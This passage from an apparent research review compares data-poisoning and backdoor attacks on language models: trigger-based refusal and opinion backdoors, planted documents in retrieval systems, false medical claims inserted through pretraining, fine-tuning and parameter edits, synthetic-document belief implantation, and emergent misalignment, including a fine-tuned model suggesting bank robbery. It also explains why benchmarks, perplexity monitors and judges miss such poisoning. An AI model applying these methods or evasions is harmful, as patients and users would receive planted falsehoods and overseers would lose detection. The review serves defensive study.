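The success of the attacks depended on how little new text the model had to compose rather than on how easily a user could see the fault. Refusals were much easier to teach than slanted opinions, but wrong labels, which are as plausible as slanted opinions, succeeded even more often than refusals. The high baseline for wrong labels exaggerates the difference, but the attack still flipped more than nine-tenths of the cases that a clean model would not already have labeled as the attacker wanted.

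Success also depended strongly on the trigger, which the averages don't show. When the trigger was a single inserted word, slanted opinions succeeded 65% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and refusals about 92% to 95%. When it was a year, slanted opinions succeeded only 5% to 13% of the time, while refusals ranged from 45% to 93%. In three of the 20 pairings of model and method, slanted opinions succeeded more often than refusals. Li and colleagues suspect that a number such as a year is too indistinct for the model to connect with the behavior. If so, a weak trigger lowers the success rate of a demanding behavior much more than that of a simple one.

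The newer results partly support the 2023 findings on model size. Slanted opinions rose from 33% to 57% between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the brand attack on OPT also worked better on larger models. Plausible goals therefore became easier to induce with size in all three studies. Conspicuous goals show no common trend. Broken output became harder to induce in the largest T5 model, while the middle-sized OPT model learned to refuse fastest. Refusals rose slightly with size in Llama 2, and the number of poisoned samples needed to induce gibberish through pretraining hardly changed. None of these models exceeds 13 billion parameters. Size is also not the only influence, since at poison rates up to 5% the brand attack worked less well on Llama 2 than on an older model of similar size.

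### Documents planted for a system to find

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for the few texts that best match a question, often five, and a language model answers from them. An attacker who can add a page to the collection may change the answer immediately. This is not strictly data poisoning, because the model's training stays the same. It is useful here because it allows a comparison between getting a model to say something false and getting it to say nothing, without the model having to learn either behavior.

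The best-known attack that induces false answers is PoisonedRAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues reported that it succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) tested attacks that induce refusals with one planted document per question. Its own method blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model and the collection. A version of PoisonedRAG adapted to produce refusals blocked between 1% and 53%.

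False answers may look easier to induce in those figures because of the number of documents planted. One planted document has to compete with four genuine ones, while five can crowd out the genuine ones altogether. A fair comparison has to test both goals in the same system. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang of the pretraining study) did this. Its default system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five texts per question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, seven methods for planting false answers succeeded 78% of the time on average, and three methods for blocking answers to particular questions succeeded 77% of the time.

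PoisonedRAG itself managed only 62% to 64% there, which the researchers attribute to the different language model. Their benchmark includes both PoisonedRAG and the version that Shafran and colleagues adapted for refusals, so it comes close to testing one method on two goals. The averages over five question sets are:

| Document collection | False answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 83% |
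| With extra texts that give the correct answer | 23% | 6% |
| With many more such texts | 6% | 3% |

In the original collections, refusals were slightly easier to induce than false answers. Adding correct texts weakened both attacks, but it weakened the refusal attack more. Much of this difference arose in retrieval. In two of the expanded collections, the search retrieved far fewer of the planted refusals than of the planted falsehoods. A text that makes a false claim about a subject may resemble a question about that subject more than a text that offers no information does. In another expanded collection, where the search retrieved both about equally well, false answers succeeded 21% of the time and refusals 13%.

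The two goals differed more when defenses were in place. On Natural Questions, two defenses that change how the system handles the retrieved texts cut refusals from 87% to 1% or less, but reduced PoisonedRAG's false answers only from 62% to 57% or 58%. A model that also draws on its own knowledge may be able to supply an answer when the retrieved texts give none, but it has less need to when they give a false one. A filter for unpredictable text stopped neither attack. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, did best, reducing false answers to 5% and refusals to 1%.

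The choice of method can affect an attack's success more than the choice of goal. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested three attacks meant to make the system refuse any question containing a trigger. On Natural Questions, the attacks succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time. Some false answers are also easier to induce than others, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) recommends that researchers compare methods using the same false answer to each question, so that a method doesn't look strong just because its false answers were easy to induce.

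An attacker can also use the same refusal for many questions, while a false answer has to fit one. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) used 785 planted texts to target 4,232 questions, or more than five questions per text. PoisonedRAG's original design used five texts per question.

### A visible failure with an ordinary explanation

Refusals are hard to classify as conspicuous or plausible. In an example from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a user asks how many seasons of *The O.C.* there are, and the poisoned system answers six. The correct number is four, which anyone can look up. In an example from Shafran and colleagues, a user asks the same about *Goliath*, and the system returns an apology saying that the documents it found do not mention the number of seasons. This user knows that the system has failed, but has no reason to suspect an attacker.

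Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is stealthier than a false answer because nobody can fact-check it and language models often decline to answer anyway. Their attack aimed to make the model refuse with one of three familiar excuses: missing information, possible harm, or the risk of spreading falsehoods. A refusal is enough for an attacker who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

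The argument holds for the cause of the failure but not for the failure itself. Someone who gets no answer can rephrase the question or search elsewhere, while someone who believes a false answer has no reason to keep looking. A refusal is also plausible only as long as the user can't tell whether the question should have been answered. People who can't see a company's documents will accept that the information is missing, but they are less likely to accept that a chatbot can't name the largest state.

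Training a model to be cautious can make such excuses easier to induce. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark were more vulnerable to attacks that block answers, probably because the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to respond. Li and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge had difficulty identifying the prompts that triggered their refusal backdoor.

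Refusal backdoors may also overlap with ordinary caution in the model's internal workings. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, separated the internal activity of backdoored models into features and turned individual features down. They report that refusal backdoors resist suppression more than others do, likely because they reuse the mechanisms behind legitimate refusals. Their measurements on one 8-billion-parameter model partly support this. They tested five features that several backdoors shared. Turning down any one of three features almost completely stopped a backdoor that printed a fixed, threatening sentence, but only one of the five had the same effect on refusals. Turning down each of the other four reduced refusals by between 0% and 68%. If the explanation is right, a developer who suppresses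 a refusal backdoor this way risks weakening legitimate refusals too.

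## False medical claims in training data

False medical claims are especially dangerous because a patient may act on them before anyone checks. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which PSNet summarized, measured how little false training text it takes to make a model produce such claims more often. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no trigger in their attack and trained models from scratch on poisoned versions of The Pile, an open dataset of web pages, books, code and research papers.

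### From 60 topics to vaccines

The team began with 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, spread across about 4.5% of its documents. Most of the references come from PubMed's collections of biomedical papers and abstracts, which outsiders can't easily alter, but a significant share comes from a scrape of the open web.

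GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles for each attacked topic and 50,000 for each field, so the team attacked ten topics per field and could use the other ten as controls. They trained seven models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens per model. They trained one on only the original data. For the other six, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens (about 157 million or 314 million) with false articles. The articles for one field contain about 30 million tokens, so these six models must have trained on each article several times.

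The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the attacked topics and about medical topics that the articles had not targeted. The researchers then lowered the share of poisoned data and targeted vaccines instead. The lowest share that significantly increased harmful text was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers' estimate that this attack took 2,000 articles and cost five dollars.

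### How much more harm

Alber and colleagues tested these models, none of which was a chatbot, by giving them short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks", and letting each model continue for at least 30 tokens. Reviewers then read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

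At a poison rate of 0.001%, just over 7% of the passages were harmful. The researchers called this "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content," which could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If it was relative, the clean model's rate was just under 7% and the poison added about a third of a percentage point. If it was in percentage points, the clean model's rate was between 2% and 3%, and the poison roughly tripled it.

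The second reading fits the statistics better. Carew, a physician who summarized the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance if the poison had no effect. To reach that value, reviewers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model if the rise were a third of a point, but only 100 to 200 from each if it were 4.8 points. The smaller number is consistent with the hundreds of passages that the team reviewed.

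The attack therefore had a large relative effect but a small absolute one. About 93% of the poisoned model's passages were still harmless, and the p-value is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so a repeat of the experiment might give a noticeably different figure. The attack used about 1 million poisoned tokens, the same amount at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor was clearly effective. The backdoor was much more reliable, though the two experiments used different models and tests.

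The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker must keep the poison rate constant. Souly and colleagues found that the rate hardly mattered for their backdoors, but their result may not apply here. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, but a larger dataset would include more accurate writing about vaccines, which could weaken the effect of the false claims.

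### Why medical exams missed the poison

The poisoned models matched clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. MedQA takes its questions from professional licensing exams, and MedMCQA takes its questions from entrance exams and covers more than 2,000 topics. The other three were PubMedQA and two medical parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Medical exam scores can miss the poisoning partly because the exams cover far more of medicine than the attack did. If 1% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions concerned an attacked topic, and the poison turned all of those answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by one percentage point. That is less than the random error in a score based on that many questions.

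The multiple-choice format also hides the damage, because the score depends only on which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. Poisoning can make a false statement much more likely without making it more likely than the correct answer. The score then stays the same, but the false statement will sometimes appear when the model writes freely. PubMedQA is even less suitable because it supplies the research abstract that each question is about, so a model can answer without relying on what it learned in training.

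The weakness of the models may also help explain why the poisoned ones scored about as well as clean ones. A model of this size probably does little better than guess on a licensing exam, so its score has little room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a later study of fine-tuning found the same result with GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

To expose the poison, a benchmark would need open-ended questions about the attacked subject and a grader who knows the medicine. Detecting a rise from 2.4% to 7.2% with 80% probability takes about 240 graded passages from each model, all on that subject. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't know which subject to test and usually has no clean version to compare it with.

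Asking a model directly about a falsified fact can fail to reveal the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, then had them play a game in which they answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital. A fixed rule turned the answers into a choice among eight cities. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 18 choices switched from the true capital to the planted one, but in 12 of those cases the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. If the same is true of medical knowledge, a test should include treatment decisions as well as facts.

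Graders also have to read answers for meaning. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that misreported legal action against 183 people as 183 arrests for arson. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the number 183, so a search for the number would have missed the other eight.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

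Alber and colleagues first tried three ordinary remedies on their poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The first two had little chance of working because the models had never learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents. The failure of fine-tuning is more informative because it suggests that false claims can persist through training on sound medical text, but the researchers tested it on a model with a poison rate of 0.1%, a hundred times the lowest effective rate.

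They had more success with a check on the finished answer. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as a drug, "may treat" and a disease. Their graph contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 such facts, which a program had compiled from PubMed. The check works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and puts each into the same three-part form.
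2. A smaller language model matches the terms to the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma."
3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the claimed relation. For a negative claim, it reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no entry for aspirin as a treatment for that condition.
4. If the program can't verify the claims, it flags the answer as possible misinformation.

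The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. This figure is its recall, the share of harmful passages that it flagged. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really were harmful. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The reported F1 was 85.7%, so precision follows from rearranging the formula:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

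About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The researchers also report that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly, and that figure reveals how many harmless passages it flagged. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) puts the size of the test at 1,000 passages. For a test of that size, the published percentages imply roughly these counts:

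| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless passages | 161 | 124 |

The check flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Because about 71% of the test passages were harmful, a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 83%, almost as high as the check's own score. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless.

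Most errors seem to come from turning prose into claims and from gaps in the graph. When the researchers skipped the prose and tested claims taken directly from the graph, along with scrambled versions of them, the F1 for individual claims rose from 80.5% to 99.3%. But real answers include true statements that the graph lacks, and the program can't distinguish these from false ones. The listed relations cover areas such as treatments, causes, diagnoses and side effects, but not doses, so a wrong dose of the right drug would be hard to check this way.

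### Editing one false fact into a model

An attacker who has a copy of a model can change its parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this to models with 6 to 8 billion parameters in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. Their method relies on earlier findings that certain layers of a language model store facts somewhat like a lookup table. A drug's name produces one pattern of activity, and the layer converts it into another that leads to words about what the drug does. Han and colleagues calculated a change to one layer that made the first pattern lead to a false fact of their choice. For example, a model that had associated insulin with treating high blood sugar would then associate it with treating low blood sugar, a potentially fatal error.

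The edit changed about 1.1% of a model's parameters. Across 1,025 medical facts, it made the false completion much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), reports that the attack on a model with 6 billion parameters succeeded on 99.7% of the original prompts and 95.0% of reworded ones. The model's perplexity on medical text stayed at 7.82, so a monitor that checks for general damage would not detect the attack.

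Exams can reveal these edits if the questions concern the edited facts. Han and colleagues wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 licensing-exam questions and planted the statements in a version of Llama 3. The altered model answered 36% of the questions differently from the original. This result supports the view that Alber and colleagues' benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning partly because so few questions concerned the poisoned facts. It also shows that a planted fact often fails to affect the answer to a more complex question about the same subject.

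Han and colleagues report that the false facts "persist", but they tested this by asking about other things during a conversation. A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so the result is little evidence of whether the facts would survive further training. As a defense, they suggest comparing a downloaded model's digital fingerprint with the original's. This would expose an edited copy, but a model that learned false claims from its training data has no clean original to compare it with.

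### Teaching bad advice in fine-tuning

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to corrupt the advice models give about individual patients. They fine-tuned nine models on up to 1,000 summaries of hospital notes and tested them on 200 others. The poisoned answers advised against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribed a dangerous drug combination that included ibuprofen, or ordered unnecessary scans. The table shows how often three of the models gave each kind of advice after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned answers.

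| Model | Recommends the vaccine (clean → poisoned) | Prescribes the dangerous combination (clean → poisoned) | Orders an MRI scan (clean → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

These changes are many times larger than the one from poisoned pretraining data, and the advice came with a justification tailored to the patient. Yang and colleagues argue that having to write a convincing reason makes the behavior harder to teach than a fixed wrong label. In their experiments, success kept rising as the poisoned share of the examples grew, and for CT scans and X-rays it leveled off only at about 75%.

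But the medical experiment did not teach a simpler behavior under the same conditions, and its lack of a trigger could also explain the result. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, clean and poisoned examples didn't conflict, because the trigger indicated which behavior to use. In the medical experiment, every clean example taught the model to give good advice on the same kind of question that the poisoned examples taught it to answer badly. Poison might need to outnumber clean data in that situation, however plausible the target behavior is.

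GPT-4o's exam scores gave little sign of the poisoning. In nine comparisons between clean and poisoned versions on three medical benchmarks, the poisoned model scored lower in six and about the same or higher in three. The clearest drop was 3.7 points on MedMCQA for the model that discouraged vaccination, more than three times the statistical error. Someone with a matched clean model might notice that drop, but anyone else would learn very little from a score a few points lower.

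Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, and reported that its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would be right half the time if both kinds of answer were equally common, so such a low figure probably reflects how the test was set up or scored. The result is evidence that GPT-4 failed to recognize the bad advice, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

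### Scattered errors and chosen answers

The two more reliable attacks also require more access. Han and colleagues' attacker must alter a model and persuade others to use the altered copy, while Yang and colleagues' attacker must control much of the fine-tuning data. Alber and colleagues' attacker only has to get text into a pretraining dataset. However, Alber and colleagues inserted the text themselves and did not test whether a crawler or filter would have excluded it.

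That attacker gets a model that makes more harmful statements overall. This could suit someone who wants to spread distrust of vaccines and doesn't care which false claim a user sees. A company that wants a model to recommend its drug needs the same answer almost every time, and the pretraining study did not test for that. How believable a claim is may also affect how readily a model learns it.

Model size is another reason for caution. The team poisoned its own models, which had at most 4 billion parameters, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, has described the study as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. A larger model might resist a few false articles because it has learned more correct medical information, or it might learn more from each of them. Yang and colleagues found that size gave no protection in fine-tuning, where Llama 2 models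 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters responded similarly to increasing amounts of poisoned data.

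## False facts ranked by how believable they are

The medical experiments didn't compare believable falsehoods with absurd ones, so they don't show whether believability affects how readily a model learns a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly, although it wasn't a study of attacks. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it, to see how it then behaves.

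Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. It trains a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen false fact as true. This section follows Slocum and colleagues in saying that a model believes a fact only to the extent that it uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

### Twenty-four facts in four groups

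The researchers wrote 24 false facts and sorted them by how strongly each conflicts with what a model has already learned. A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Group | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the event |
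| Subtle technical claims | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Absurdities | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science, history or common knowledge |

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Under the false inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth, and the planets could not keep stable orbits.

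The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on each false fact. Each copy's training data contained 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that supported the fact with a detailed background story, plus an equal number of ordinary web pages. Another language model classified each copy's answers as fitting the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

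The events after the cutoff are the least informative group. The researchers started from surprising real events, and the false version often said that the surprising thing had not happened, which the untrained Llama already treated as likely. It also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events. The other three groups are a better test because the training had to change which version the model treated as likely.

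Slocum and colleagues also tried editing the model's parameters directly, as Han and colleagues had done with medical facts. This method performed poorly in every group, and the researchers struggled to break a detailed story into single-fact edits.

### How many documents a belief takes

To find how many documents it takes to instill a false belief, the team trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle technical claims and events before the cutoff. Belief in the absurd claims kept growing up to 40,000 documents.

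The experiment shows that an absurd fact needs more text than a believable one, but four doses are too few to show exactly how much more. It is also better controlled than most comparisons between induced behaviors, because the model, the kind of document, the doses and the tests were the same for every group.

Absurd facts also needed more varied training documents. In another experiment, the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so a model given 2,000 documents was trained on each one about 20 times. This made little difference for the more believable facts. However, belief in one absurd claim fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000. The claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that makes reviewers skip the code beneath it. These figures are for a single fact, but the researchers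 report that repetition was a poor substitute for new documents across the absurd group.

### Predicting belief from the model's own probabilities

Sorting facts into four groups relies on human judgment, so the team also used the model to measure believability. They gave the untrained Llama multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. They averaged the log probabilities for each fact.

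An invented example shows why the logarithm helps. Suppose the model gives the false option a probability of 0.2 for the Kansas vote, 0.01 for a wrong baking temperature and 0.0001 for the wrong law of gravity. The natural logarithms are:

ln 0.2 ≈ −1.6; ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6; ln 0.0001 ≈ −9.2.

The baking and gravity figures both look like zero as ordinary probabilities, but on the logarithmic scale the gravity figure is twice as far from 0, the logarithm of certainty. Dividing a probability by ten subtracts 2.3 from its logarithm, so the scale can distinguish a claim to which the model assigns a low probability from one to which it assigns almost none.

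This prior log-probability predicted how well the training would work, accounting for about 60% of the variation in belief among the 24 facts on most of the tests (r² near 0.6). The researchers also asked the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted the outcome less well.

The correlation overstates how much believability affects learning because it compares believability with how strongly a model believes the fact after training, not with how much that belief changed. A model that starts by giving a false option a probability of 0.4 would end with a higher score than one that starts at 0.0001, even if both moved by the same amount. The dose results are better evidence that absurd facts are harder to teach.

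### Belief under challenge

An attack achieves less if a doubtful user can talk the model out of a false claim with one more question. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested their models under several kinds of pressure.

The researchers first warned a model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. This lowered belief only slightly. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false fact over four turns, and models trained on the more believable facts mostly held their position. In the Kansas example, 59% of voters had actually rejected the amendment, but the trained model maintained that it had passed by 52% to 48% and attributed this to high turnout in rural counties. An unmodified model that was given the false account in its instructions eventually conceded that its story had problems.

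Models held absurd beliefs less consistently than plausible ones. The model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked for a critique of a text that stated it. Models also tended to reject absurdities when they had to choose between complete true and false accounts shown side by side. When the researchers began every training document with a notice that its contents were false, belief in the absurdities fell, while belief in the more plausible false facts barely changed.

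The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, using six facts from the three groups that predate the cutoff. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false facts, and the model switched between the true and false versions partway through in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved toward the truth on absurd facts and toward the falsehood on believable ones.

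Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, belief dropped substantially in most groups. But a search result that supported the falsehood swayed an unmodified model about as easily. A model with web access might therefore correct a planted belief or adopt a new false one, depending on what it finds.

A later study by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, partly supports the ranking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to accept any false fact placed in a marked part of its instructions, then tested it with new facts from the same four groups. When a user pushed back, the model's belief was weak on absurd facts, but also on events after its cutoff. The researchers think belief in recent events was weak because the model knew nothing about them and therefore attributed the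 information to its instructions. Evidently, a model may not firmly believe a claim that conflicts little with its existing knowledge if it can tell where the claim came from.

### Separating planted facts from real knowledge

A model might defend a claim in conversation while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one on 200 true and false statements about subjects such as companies and plants, then applied it to the planted facts. For most of the believable ones, the probe classified the planted fact as true and the real fact as false. It made this mistake much less often on the absurd ones.

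The researchers then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, in which they planted 20 false and 20 true facts. They searched for any single pattern of activity that separated the planted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each one on a subject left out of the search. The patterns distinguished the absurdities and the subtle technical claims from true statements, but missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it.

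A probe may pick out a planted fact even when the model believes it. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on traces left by this wording. Sutradhar and Roger instead measured disbelief by checking how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers as it answered. In models that had each learned one false fact through synthetic documents, these words were about as faint for the planted fact as for true ones, but they were stronger for other false facts.

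It is also hard to tell whether a model believes a false fact or is only acting as if it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs planted with synthetic documents may still reflect role-playing, or may appear in some contexts and not in others. To address role-playing, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions, but its apparent belief fell sharply when they told it to examine its own reasoning. The trained models did not show this drop. The concern about context applies most clearly to the absurdities, as the model with two views of gravity shows. The distinction hardly matters to someone who receives a wrong answer, but it helps predict whether the same error will turn up in the next task.

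### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capital cities shows that models can repeat a false fact much more consistently than they use it. They trained eight models on 1,000 blatantly false statements per country, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of tests. In the guessing game, they preferred it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

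In the game, Gemma 2 9B chose the correct capital 88.1% of the time after training on true facts and 61.7% after training on false ones. Most of the additional errors were cities that nobody had planted. A partly absorbed falsehood can evidently make a model less accurate without making it consistently give the answer an attacker wants.

These results fit the idea that models can repeat absurd facts without using them in related reasoning, but they don't establish it, because Tian and Rizoiu did not include believable capitals for comparison. Their training text may also explain the results, since it consisted of short statements built from templates. Slocum and colleagues found that varying the documents made little difference to how models answered direct questions but greatly improved their use of the fact in related reasoning. In that study, models applied some planted facts to distantly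 related questions. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

### Conspicuous falsehoods are harder to plant

Among false facts, the more conspicuous ones are harder to induce. Teaching a model a claim that a reader would reject at once takes more text, and more varied text, and questioning dislodges it more easily. A false report of a minor event is easy to teach and hard to dislodge. This pattern does not extend to gibberish, which is as conspicuous as an output can be but takes only a few hundred documents to teach.

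The two results are compatible because the behaviors conflict with earlier training in different ways. A model can learn a gibberish backdoor without unlearning anything, because the trigger is so rare. An inverse-cube law, however, contradicts what the model has already learned about gravity. How conspicuous a behavior is therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to induce, unless one also knows what earlier learning it has to replace.

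The ranking also reflects how easily a model can be trained to accept a claim, which may differ from how believable the claim is to a user. Slocum and colleagues classed as absurd the claim that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Many experienced bakers would spot the error, but a beginner might believe it. Conversely, a Kansas voter would probably notice a false result that a model accepts easily. An attacker gains most from claims that are unfamiliar to both the model and the user. This suggests that a false detail about an obscure drug would be easier to plant than a false claim about aspirin, but the study's only medical fact was a committee's vote on a treatment for the nerve disease ALS.

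The researchers planted six of the false facts in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. They suspect this is because larger models generalize better from a small amount of training text. Alber and colleagues tested small medical models, which left open whether model size matters. This result bears on that question, but only for fine-tuning.

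### Why these doses are not an attack budget

The lower end of the range, 1 million tokens, matches the amount of false text in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment, but the match means little. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chat model on their documents, which made up about half of the data for that training. In the vaccine experiment, the false articles were a tiny fraction of the pretraining data. Slocum and colleagues also looked for a consistent belief in a particular fact, while Alber and colleagues looked for a small rise in harmful text.

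Slocum and colleagues also tested their models right after planting the facts, so their study doesn't show whether the extensive clean post-training that normally follows pretraining would weaken a planted belief. Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on the truth restored the correct answer to a direct question but did not repair the decisions that depended on it. A developer can do this training only after discovering which fact is wrong.

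The doses could therefore be far too low or too high for a real attack. The ranking of the groups is more likely to carry over to pretraining, since the web contains much more accurate text about gravity than about a golfer's decision to turn down a contract. This is an inference, and testing it would require poisoning pretraining data with false facts that vary in believability.

### Subtly and obviously wrong advice

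Researchers have also compared believable and absurd errors when studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

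Training on either kind of wrong advice made the model malicious on 44 test questions about other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice, but the scoring may account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers.

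*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with false answers that were otherwise harmless. The researchers sorted wrong answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level separately. In trivia, a mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in trivia, cooking and sports.

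The studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of error does more harm. All the wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' study could hurt someone who followed it, and they compared only two levels of wrongness. More importantly for poisoning, both teams measured a side effect of training rather than how many examples the model needed to learn the wrong answers.

In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, models at every level learned to give answers about as wrong as those in the training data, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers on multiple-choice questions. As with the false capitals, it was easier to get a model to state an absurdity than to believe it. The researchers then planted 12 false news events one at a time and found that misalignment was highest where the model's internal activity still favored the real event. For 11 of the 12, planting the event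 through a coherent story in which it had happened produced less misalignment than through answers generated under an instruction simply to assert it.

This gives believable falsehoods another advantage for an attacker. Before training, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-event dataset, although it and a second filter caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues expect standard behavioral tests to reveal broad misalignment after training. But the falsehoods that a model accepts most fully cause the least misalignment, so those tests are least likely to expose them.

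## Claims planted in web comments

In the experiments on medical claims and false facts, researchers put the false text directly into the training data. An outsider would have to get it onto a web page that later ends up in a training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to a comment posted under an article or blog entry, then trained models to measure the effect of planted claims. They also compared claims with gibberish at a step that the earlier pretraining experiments had skipped. Gibberish did far worse than claims at that step, although it is easy to teach.

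### From a comment box to a training corpus

The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

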